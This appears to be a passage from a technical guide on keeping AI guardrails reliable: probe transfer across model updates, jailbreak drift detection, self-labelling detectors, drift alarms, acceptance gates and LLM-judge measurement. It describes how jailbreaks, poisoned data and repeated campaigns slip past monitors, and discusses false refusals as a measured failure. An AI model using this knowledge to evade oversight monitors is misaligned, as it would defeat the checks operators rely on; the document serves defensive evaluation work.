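The angle between the old and new models' safety directions is also a poor guide. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied base-model probes to models distilled from larger ones. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. According to Shire and Kim, at their default threshold the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful, which would have caused more false refusals even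 though AUROC had barely changed.

An operator therefore has reason to run both checks after an update. Re-scoring old labelled prompts shows whether the ranking still holds, and re-scoring stored harmless prompts shows whether *T* still gives the intended false-positive rate. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. But Duan reports no false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so the low risk from quantization is established only for ranking.

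### The probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the prompts, and they also found that a fixed threshold can fail. Their findings informed the cyberattack probes that Google uses on Gemini.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with computer code to an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because a short harmful request hardly affects the average over so much code. Probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead flag too many very long harmless prompts, which are likely to contain a few tokens with high scores. One such probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82.1% of long ones at the same threshold.

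The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts and 1.2% of long ones, and missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Changing how a probe combines its scores can therefore make one threshold work for both short and long prompts, but it doesn't protect against every change in the input.

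These tests do not cover what happens when Google replaces the Gemini model that the probes read. Shire and Kim's results suggest that the threshold would need checking after such a change. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, in which one percentage point of false positives on ordinary harmless prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. False positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks get a twenty-fifth of the weight given to those on ordinary prompts. To apply this rule to a new model, the operator has to re-score labelled attacks as well as harmless prompts. This takes more data than re-setting a 1% threshold, but the attack scores also show whether detection has fallen.

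## Detecting drift and repairing the classifier: two experiments

Traffic can change without warning, so a guardrail can miss a new kind of attack for months. Replacing a model is easier to handle because the operator knows the date and can recheck its thresholds the same day. Two experiments tested ways to adapt classifiers to changes in traffic. In one, a jailbreak detector retrained itself every week on its own decisions. In the other, a monitor raised an alarm when a classifier's errors seemed to be increasing, and a few hundred new labels were usually enough to repair the classifier.

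### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies drift using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts are real traffic from WildChat, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half of the draws favored those with the most votes, as a novice might, and the rest favored those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Most of the other 900 jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled these by hand. Nearly all the jailbreaks are reusable texts, which the researchers combined with a different harmful request each time.

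The researchers trained a detector, based on the small language model Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of labelled prompts and did not update it afterwards. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new jailbreaks became popular. They assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes, so the study covers drift in traffic but not in policy.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

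Labelling every new prompt by hand would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues had the detector produce its own labels each week.

1. The current detector labels each of the week's prompts as a jailbreak or as harmless.
2. The system adds these prompts to the training data and treats the labels as correct.
3. It trains a new detector on everything collected so far, including the first month's prompts.
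4. The new detector screens the next week's traffic.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can work if attacks change gradually. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a familiar jailbreak scores 0.95. A new variant scores only 0.7, but the detector still labels it a jailbreak, and after retraining it scores 0.95 too. The next variant would have scored 0.4 with the old detector but scores 0.7 with the new one. The detector can follow a long series of changes if it recognizes each new variant when it appears.

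| Share of jailbreaks caught | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-labelling cut the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, the same reduction as using correct labels for every prompt. In the last month alone, the unchanged detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining once a month gave the same result.

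Live traffic would probably be harder for the detector. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks are based on only 76 distinct texts, so the detector processed the popular ones many times. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it. An operator would have to recheck the threshold after every retraining.

The biggest difference may be how common the attacks are. Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in the dataset. With a true-positive rate of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would correctly label about 3,890 jailbreaks and mislabel about 20 harmless prompts, so over 99% of its "jailbreak" labels would be right. In the hypothetical service from the first section, with 1,000 harmful exchanges in a million, the same rates would give 997 correct "jailbreak" labels and 999 wrong ones. About half of the "jailbreak" examples used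 to train the next detector would then be harmless.

### How self-labelling repeats mistakes

If a new jailbreak scores below the threshold, it enters the training data labeled as harmless. The next detector, trained on that label, labels more examples of the jailbreak as harmless, and with more confidence. False refusals can reinforce themselves in the same way.

Piet and colleagues looked for conditions in which self-labelling breaks down. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives.

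| Setup | No retraining | Correct labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining of the output layer only | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

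In every row but the top one, self-labelling did slightly worse than no retraining, while correct labels still worked almost perfectly. The table shows that self-labelling can lose its whole advantage over no retraining. It doesn't prove that self-labelling can do worse, because Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once and the 98.0% for the unchanged detector has a margin of error of two percentage points.

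They also tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about, but the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. OpenAI's 2022 procedure also selected uncertain items, but people labelled them. A detector that labels its own uncertain items trains on the labels most likely to be wrong.

Research on malware detectors, which also have to keep up with attackers, suggests that how well self-labelling works depends heavily on the data. *SEED* (2026) compares self-labels with security analysts' labels. On the BODMAS dataset, self-labels gave slightly better detection when only 10% of the data was labelled (0.751 against 0.719), but analysts' labels were better from 20% upwards. On the AndroZoo dataset, self-labels did much worse than analysts' labels. *ADAPT* (2025) identifies another risk, that an attacker could plant samples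 in the unlabelled data to make a detector reinforce its wrong predictions.

A few human labels may prevent some of this. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), people label the most informative new samples before the detector labels anything. The partly updated detector then labels only the samples it is confident about. This order makes early errors less likely to spread, though the detector can still mislabel samples it is confident about.

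### A monitor that tests what a prompt does

A detector trained on past jailbreaks may miss one that looks completely different. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate four-step monitor that tests whether a text gets a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the language model's answers, and the monitor examines only prompts that led to a harmful one.
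2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the harmful request from the text around it, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to the model Mistral 7B.
4. The moderation service checks the ten answers. If they contain at least five different categories of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

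Counting categories of harm rather than harmful answers prevents a common false alarm. Some long prompts lead the model to ignore the substituted request and answer the original one every time. All ten answers may then be harmful, but they fall into one category. Only a reusable jailbreak should produce harmful answers in many categories.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar attacks. But on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in the dataset, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor also caught about three quarters of the successful jailbreaks in the dataset that the detector missed.

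In a service with a million exchanges a day, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false reports, so the monitor is not suited to labelling training data by itself. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts use it to find new attacks and add the confirmed ones to the detector's training data. This would correct some mistakes that self-labelling would otherwise repeat. However, if the moderation service misses the harm in an answer, the prompt never gets past the first step and the monitor cannot find the jailbreak.

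### Separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu leave the classifier unchanged and add two probes that estimate when its verdicts are wrong, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. The probes read the classifier's activations, so the operator has to run the classifier itself. Both probes were trained on examples that GPT-5-Nano, a language model acting as a judge, labelled according to a written policy. Its labels matched the human labels on 92% of the items in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 93% in the WildGuardMix dataset.

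A single probe for both verdicts would give misleading probabilities. Take all the items that receive a certain score from such a probe. If *w* is the share of them with a "safe" verdict, and *q_safe* and *q_unsafe* are the shares of correct verdicts in each group, the best single estimate is

*m* = *w* × *q_safe* + (1 − *w*) × *q_unsafe*.

Suppose 90% of these items have a "safe" verdict, which is right 95% of the time, and 10% have an "unsafe" verdict, which is right 45% of the time. Then *m* is 0.90. This is close to the accuracy of the "safe" verdicts, but it makes the "unsafe" verdicts look reliable too, even though most of them are false refusals.

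Separate calibration, which converts the same probe score into a different probability for each verdict, would fix this example. But the signs of a missed harm in the activations may differ from those of a false refusal, and a single linear probe applies only one set of weights to the activations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the classifier Beaver agreed with the judge on 86.7% of items after correction by a shared probe, and on 88.9% when the shared probe had separate calibrations. With separate probes, agreement was 92.0%, with or without separate calibrations. Across three classifiers, two datasets and ten random splits, separate probes gave higher agreement in all 60 comparisons.

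The layer reverses a verdict, blocking a passed item or passing a blocked one, when the estimated probability that the verdict is correct falls below one half. The table shows the results before and after correction, scored against the judge.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the judge | Missed harms caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
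| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six cases, but in three of them the layer caught more harm while also causing more false refusals. For Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, it caught 70.3% of the missed harms while the false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. That is worthwhile in this dataset, where the classifier's misses alone made up at least 8% of all items. In the hypothetical service, the same change would block about 31,000 more harmless exchanges a day. Only 1,000 exchanges a day are harmful, so the layer could catch at most 703 more of them, or one for every 44 additional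 false refusals.

Reversing a verdict at a cut-off of one half treats a leak and a false refusal as equally bad. An operator could choose a different cut-off for each verdict, but would first have to calibrate the probes on traffic with a realistic share of harm.

The layer also learns the judge's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same corrections against human labels, agreement rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. The largest fall was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard was trained on much of that dataset, so its outputs already matched almost all the human labels, and the layer could add little beyond the judge's disagreements with those labels.

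Access to the activations matters most for catching missed harms. On PKU-SafeRLHF, probes with access to Llama-Guard-3's activations caught 70.3% of the harms it missed, while probes limited to its confidence score caught 22.4%. An operator who rents a classifier through an API would therefore lose most of this benefit.

The method can also help when the policy changes. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had not learned this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they caught violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the rules they had learned. The probes reduced this gap to 1.8 points or less. They also helped on WildGuardMix, but a gap remained.

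### An alarm without labels

If the probes are well calibrated to current traffic, their average estimated chance of error on the items the classifier passes equals the share of those items that are missed harms. Their average on the items it blocks likewise equals the share that are false refusals. An operator could therefore measure both rates without labelling anything. But drift can make the probes less well calibrated, so Sandoval and Topcu use the estimates only to detect an increase in suspected errors.

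For each verdict, the monitor keeps two counts. One covers verdicts that the probe considers less than 50% likely to be correct, which are the ones the layer reverses. The other covers all verdicts below 95%, which makes the monitor more sensitive. The first 2,000 items establish the normal rate of suspects, *r₀*. For each later item, the monitor updates a running total *S*:

- if the item is a suspect, *S* becomes max(0, *S* + ln(*r₁* / *r₀*));
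- otherwise, *S* becomes max(0, *S* + ln((1 − *r₁*) / (1 − *r₀*))).

*r₁* is a higher rate that the monitor is meant to detect. If *r₀* is 5% and *r₁* is 8%, each suspect adds 0.47 to *S* and every other item subtracts 0.032, but *S* can't fall below zero. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and *S* stays low. If 10% of items become suspects, *S* rises by an average of 0.018 per item and reaches an alarm threshold of 8 after about 440 items.

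To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu ran Llama-Guard-3 on WildGuardMix and introduced ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, that the probes had not been trained on. Each category appeared alone, in a campaign that grew steadily from zero to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. With ten random seeds per category, the monitor detected all 100 campaigns, when attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without a campaign.

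All ten categories mainly caused missed harm. To test the opposite error, Sandoval and Topcu built two campaigns from harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked. The monitor detected these campaigns in all 20 runs.

These campaigns are much larger than most that an operator would face. An attack rate of 11.5% is over 100 times the total share of harm in the hypothetical service. In the example above, *S* tends to rise only when more than 6.4% of items are suspects. A campaign that makes up 0.1% of traffic could raise the share of suspects from 5% to 5.1% at most, so it would set off the alarm only by chance.

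False alarms would also be more frequent in a large service. Each clean run covered 19,000 items, which a service with a million exchanges a day receives in 27 minutes. At the observed rate of 14 false alarms in 90 runs, such a service would have about eight a day. The operator could raise the alarm threshold, but detecting real campaigns would then take longer.

An operator who needs only an alarm could do without the probes. Sandoval and Topcu also tried a simpler monitor that applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the classifier's ordinary scores. It detected all 100 campaigns and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. Its median detection came at an attack rate of 13.4%, only slightly later than with the probes.

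Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested the same kind of score monitor on four classifiers and five types of shift. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of 800 tests without a false alarm on a matching stream with no shift. On more varied production traffic, its false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

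Leong's shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts, while the reference traffic was harmless. The scores would therefore change even if the classifier handled every new prompt correctly. Such an alarm shows that traffic has changed, but someone still has to label a sample to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate.

### Audits, an acceptance gate and fine-tuning

After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu try to repair the probes before they change the classifier.

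1. They draw 300 new items with the same share of campaign traffic as at the time of the alarm, and take the judge's labels for them.
2. They use some of these items to retrain the probes and the rest to recalibrate them.
3. They test the new probes on another 300 labelled items. This is an acceptance gate, which the update passes only if recall is no more than five percentage points below its value before the drift and the false-positive rate no more than five points above.
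4. If the update fails, they add 300 labels to the audit and try again, up to four attempts in total.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, the remaining option is to fine-tune the classifier.

They ran this loop on 100 drift episodes, ten for each category of harm. It repaired 79 of them, 64 on the first attempt. The loop used a median of 600 labels, enough for one audit and the gate, and a maximum of 1,500. When they allowed the audit to grow until the dataset ran out of suitable items, 87 episodes passed.

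The count of 79 probably overstates how much the updates achieved. Recall improved in only 44 of these episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median change of 1.4 percentage points. The gate compares the new probes with performance before the drift, so if the drift did little damage, an update can pass without improving anything. To count real repairs, an operator would have to run the old probes through the same gate and check that they fail.

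The gate's test set is also small. A set of 300 items contains only about 50 harmful ones, so a single item can change recall by about two points. Sandoval and Topcu put the standard error of recall at three to seven points, which is as large as the tolerance, so some updates will pass or fail by chance.

In the one episode where the researchers went on to fine-tune the classifier, the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary. They had used up all 3,720 available labels without passing the gate. On a new gate with 47 harmful items, the repaired probes caught 35, one short of the 36 needed to pass. On a larger set of 2,820 items, the same probes passed, and the original classifier passed narrowly even without probes.

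Fine-tuning used 480 labelled items and raised the classifier's own recall by an average of 6.3 points, but it also pushed the false-positive rate above the limit in four of five training runs. Fine-tuning had changed the activations, so Sandoval and Topcu refitted the probes to the new version. With the refitted probes, the false-positive rate fell to about 3.3%, and all five versions passed on the larger set.

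A tolerance of five points is also much looser for false positives than for recall. In this episode, recall could fall from 81.1% to 76.1%, while the false-positive rate could rise from 1.9% to 6.9%, more than three times its old value. None of the 79 accepted updates raised false positives by as much as one point over the old probes, but the gate would have allowed a rise of five. For a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the same rule would let the rate rise to 5.5%, eleven times its old value, so an operator would need a far tighter limit and many more harmless items to test it.

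*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updates the classifier's weights straight away. It tracks several signals, including changes in wording, attacks on identity groups and missed harm. If any signal crosses its limit, it fine-tunes the classifier on 800 labelled examples, most of which the classifier probably got wrong. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from one public dataset, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a harder set of hate speech. Part of the gain may come from the threshold, because the team aimed for 85% recall each time but set the old classifier's threshold on old data and the updated one's on new data. On the hate-speech set, false positives also rose, from about 28% to 32% of all comments. The signal for missed harm used the datasets' true labels, which an operator would not have for live traffic.

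### Later campaigns that raise no alarm

An operator faces one campaign after another, so Sandoval and Topcu also ran five chains of campaigns. After each successful repair, they added the campaign to the reference traffic at the rate it had reached when the alarm went off. They then recalibrated the monitor and introduced a different category of harm. The chains produced four, three, three, two and zero successful repairs. Three ended when a repair failed, and the other two ended when a new campaign raised no alarm.

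In one of those two chains, the monitor missed a fraud campaign after four repairs, when earlier campaigns made up 54% of the reference traffic. In the other, it missed a campaign of material harm after three repairs, when earlier campaigns made up 43%. The monitor flags increases over the reference rate of suspected errors, which the earlier campaigns had already raised.

Suppose 5% of ordinary items and 30% of campaign items are suspects. With clean reference traffic, a new campaign that reaches 11.5% of traffic raises the rate of suspects from 5% to 7.9%, which is easy to detect. If 54% of the reference traffic comes from earlier campaigns, the normal rate is already about 18.6%, and the same new campaign raises it only to 19.9%.

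The blind spot can outlast the earlier campaigns. If those campaigns stop and the operator doesn't recalibrate, the rate of suspects falls back to 5% while the reference stays at 18.6%. A new campaign of the same kind would have to exceed half of all traffic before the rate rose above the reference. Keeping the original clean reference would avoid this, but the monitor would raise alarms constantly while the earlier campaigns continued.

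Repeated repairs can also lower the standard, because each repair's result at the gate becomes the baseline for the next. If each update can lose up to five points and still pass, recall could in principle fall from 81% to 61% over four repairs. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed minimum.

The two missed campaigns raised no alarm, so no audit followed, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they cannot confirm the campaigns were harmless. Regular audits of randomly chosen traffic would have supplied labels even without an alarm.

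## Keeping offline tests and online judges consistent

Random audits constantly need fresh labels, and few operators can pay people to supply all of them. An operator can instead use an online judge, a language model that grades a sample of live traffic against a rubric (written criteria for good and bad decisions), much as Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano. The operator also runs offline tests on a fixed set of conversations before each release. If the rubric, judge or test cases change between two measurements, the error rate can appear to change even though the guardrail behaves as before.

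OpenAI has published a detailed example of both kinds of measurement. It covers the answers of ChatGPT's language model rather than the decisions of a separate classifier, but operators face the same problems when measuring a guardrail.

### One taxonomy, three measurements

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. For these areas, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what such conversations look like and which answers are good or bad. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the taxonomies to train the model and to track its answers before and after release.

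OpenAI evaluated the update in three ways. Automated graders scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how much less often answers in live traffic departed from the taxonomies. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers from the new and earlier models.

| | Offline test: answers that comply, August → October | Offline failures (calculated) | Failures in live traffic | Undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
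|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | down 89% | down 65% | down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | down 61% | down 65% | down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | down 94% | down about 80% | down 42% |

The last column has a different baseline because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. The live figure for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced along with the new model. For live traffic, OpenAI gives only relative reductions, so a 65% fall could be a drop from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

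Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If each clinician gives the correct verdict with probability *a* and their mistakes are independent, two clinicians agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², so 74% agreement corresponds to an *a* of about 85%. A perfect automated judge would then appear wrong about 15% of the time when checked against a single clinician. A majority vote of three clinicians would be right about 94% of the time, or less if hard cases mislead several of them at once. OpenAI does not report how often its automated graders agreed with the clinicians.

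### Why the offline and live figures differ

OpenAI chose the offline test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so a failure rate of 8% for psychosis and mania doesn't mean that one in twelve users with such symptoms gets a bad answer. In its system card for GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI explains that these conversations are typically very long and already contain undesired answers from earlier models. Online measurements show how common a problem is and can detect changes in how users behave.

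The live estimates have a different weakness because the relevant conversations are extremely rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten. To find enough, the company has to use a detection system that also picks up some unrelated conversations. The live failure rate therefore depends on automated judgments of both whether a conversation belongs in the sample and whether the answer was good.

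Choosing test cases from past failures also favours the new model. Suppose the old and new models are equally good, each failing on 2,000 of 100,000 prompts, with 1,000 failures in common. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new model scores 50%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes its test sets as built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, which may explain part of the jump from 27% to 92% on the mental health set. Scores on the two new sets, for mental health and emotional reliance, rose by 65 and 47 percentage points, while no score on an older set rose by more than 12.5. But the update targeted those two areas, so a real improvement would produce the same pattern.

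The addendum also shows how easily two figures on one topic can differ. It gives the August model scores of 87.4% and 80.5% on two self-harm sets. The 77% in the main report is lower than both, so it must come from a different set or a different way of grading. The addendum's main metric measures only whether an answer avoids content OpenAI prohibits. A model that refused every request would presumably score close to 100%, so an operator who wants to detect false refusals needs to include harmless requests in the test set and score them separately. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI considers both prohibited content and false refusals, and claims that the model became safer without refusing more harmless requests.

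### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has since developed a test that does aim to predict live rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe its five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. They draw random conversations from recent traffic and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The model awaiting release writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehavior.
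4. The team fixes a grader prompt for each known kind and counts how often it occurs, which gives the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score live traffic, and the team compares the two rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 series of reasoning models and 20 kinds of misbehavior. For prohibited content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests on replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests on OpenAI's difficult prompts, which come from production conversations where earlier models misbehaved, were right in 7. When smaller changes are included, the replayed conversations gave the right direction in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

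The table compares both methods with what happened when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2.

| | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts | Live rate per 100,000 answers | Forecast for GPT-5.4 from replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
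| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.4's failure rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times its live rate for sexual content and nearly 150 times for hate, so no single factor converts test rates into live rates. Zero failures on difficult prompts also doesn't guarantee zero failures in live traffic. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in live traffic it gave unsafe answers in this category at almost the same rate as its predecessor.

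The forecasts predicted the direction of change much better than its size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors around ten times larger. The forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000 answers, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

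Many of the largest errors came from the test software. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own live conversations again. Even with the same model, conversations and graders, some rates differed widely from those in production. The team suspects that differences between its sampling pipeline and the one that serves users were the cause, and has since fixed them. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also benefited from pipeline improvements made after the model came out, an advantage a company wouldn't have before a release. However, the team finalized the new forecasts before looking at the live results.

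An accurate forecast does not show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate it is compared with. Errors that affect both can even make a forecast look better. Suppose an error-free grader would give a forecast of 1 unacceptable answer per 100,000 and an observed rate of 10. If the actual grader also wrongly flags 20 acceptable answers per 100,000, the forecast rises to about 21 and the observed rate to about 30. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

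### How a judge's errors distort a rate

A judge's sensitivity is its true-positive rate for bad answers, and its specificity is 1 minus its false-positive rate. The rate it reports is a flag rate, so it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rearranging the first section's flag-rate formula to find the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models:

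true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 marks 3% of answers as bad, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Nearly two thirds of the answers it marked are fine.

Suppose the operator then switches to a new version of the judge with a specificity of 0.97 and the same sensitivity. On the same traffic, it reports a failure rate of about 4%. The dashboard shows failures rising by a third, although no answer has changed. If the operator corrects the new figure with the old specificity, the result is 2.3%, and the true rate seems to have doubled.

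Judge errors can also make an improvement look smaller. When the true rate falls from 10% to 2%, the rate measured with the first judge falls from 10.8% to 3.8%. The judge's false positives hardly change, so an 80% reduction looks like a 65% reduction.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction in simulations with a judge that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each simulation had 1,000 answers to grade and 200 with human labels. Confidence intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models answered better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The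 correction removed most of the bias, but these intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The uncertainty is a serious problem for rare failures. Suppose the operator estimated the first judge's error rates from 1,000 acceptable answers and 200 bad ones. Lee and colleagues' method then puts the true failure rate anywhere between almost zero and about 2%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the judge's 20 errors on the 1,000 acceptable answers could easily have been 12 or 28. Grading more traffic with the judge would not help. Their rule for allocating labels suggests about 14 acceptable answers for every bad one here, but an operator who builds a test from past failures collects mostly bad ones.

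If people labelled 1,200 random answers without the judge, the margin of error would be smaller, about 0.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues make the same comparison on Chatbot Arena and find that none of the seven judges they tried gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark. For rare failures, a judge becomes worthwhile when its false-positive rate is well below the failure rate the operator wants to measure.

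Another option is to have people read a sample of the answers the judge flags to measure its precision, because the true rate equals the observed rate × precision / sensitivity. In the example, precision is about 34%. Reading 400 flagged answers would estimate it to within about five percentage points, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within about 0.15 percentage points if the sensitivity is known.

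The operator has to repeat this reading for every period, because precision changes with the true rate. If the true rate tripled to 3.4%, precision would rise to 61%, and an operator still using the old precision of 34% would calculate a rate of 1.9%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on specificity remains valid when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

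### Changing the judge or the model

Williams and colleagues use recalculated scores for the original GPT-5 because OpenAI's graders had changed since that model's system card was published. With the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable". An operator can keep its own figures comparable with five habits.

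1. Give the rubric and the judge a single version number, and store it with every score. The version has to cover the judge's model, prompt and settings, and also what the judge gets to read. In a test on public chat logs, Williams and colleagues hid the tested model's reasoning from the graders, and the average forecast error for misaligned behavior went from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.
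2. Run the old and new judges on the same anchor cases, which people have already labelled. If the rubric has changed, people have to relabel the anchors first.
3. Rescore stored samples of past traffic with the new judge.
4. Add production errors to the regression set once auditors have confirmed them.
5. Keep some cases out of all tuning, including the tuning of the judge's prompt.

Having both judges grade the same anchors makes it easier to tell a real change in strictness from chance. Suppose the old judge makes 20 errors on 1,000 acceptable answers and the new one makes 30. If they graded separate sets of answers, the difference could easily be chance. On the same set, the operator might see that the new judge repeats the 20 old errors and adds ten more. If the two judges were equally strict, the chance of all ten differences going the same way would be only about 0.2%. A person can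 also read those ten answers to see what the new judge is rejecting.

Rescoring past samples with the new judge makes earlier rates comparable with current ones. Last month's sample showed 3% with the old judge and shows 4% with the new one, the same as this month, so the apparent rise disappears from the chart. The operator can do this only if it has kept the conversations, which privacy commitments may rule out. Rescoring also can't explain every change in the rate. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, possibly because of changes to the system prompt.

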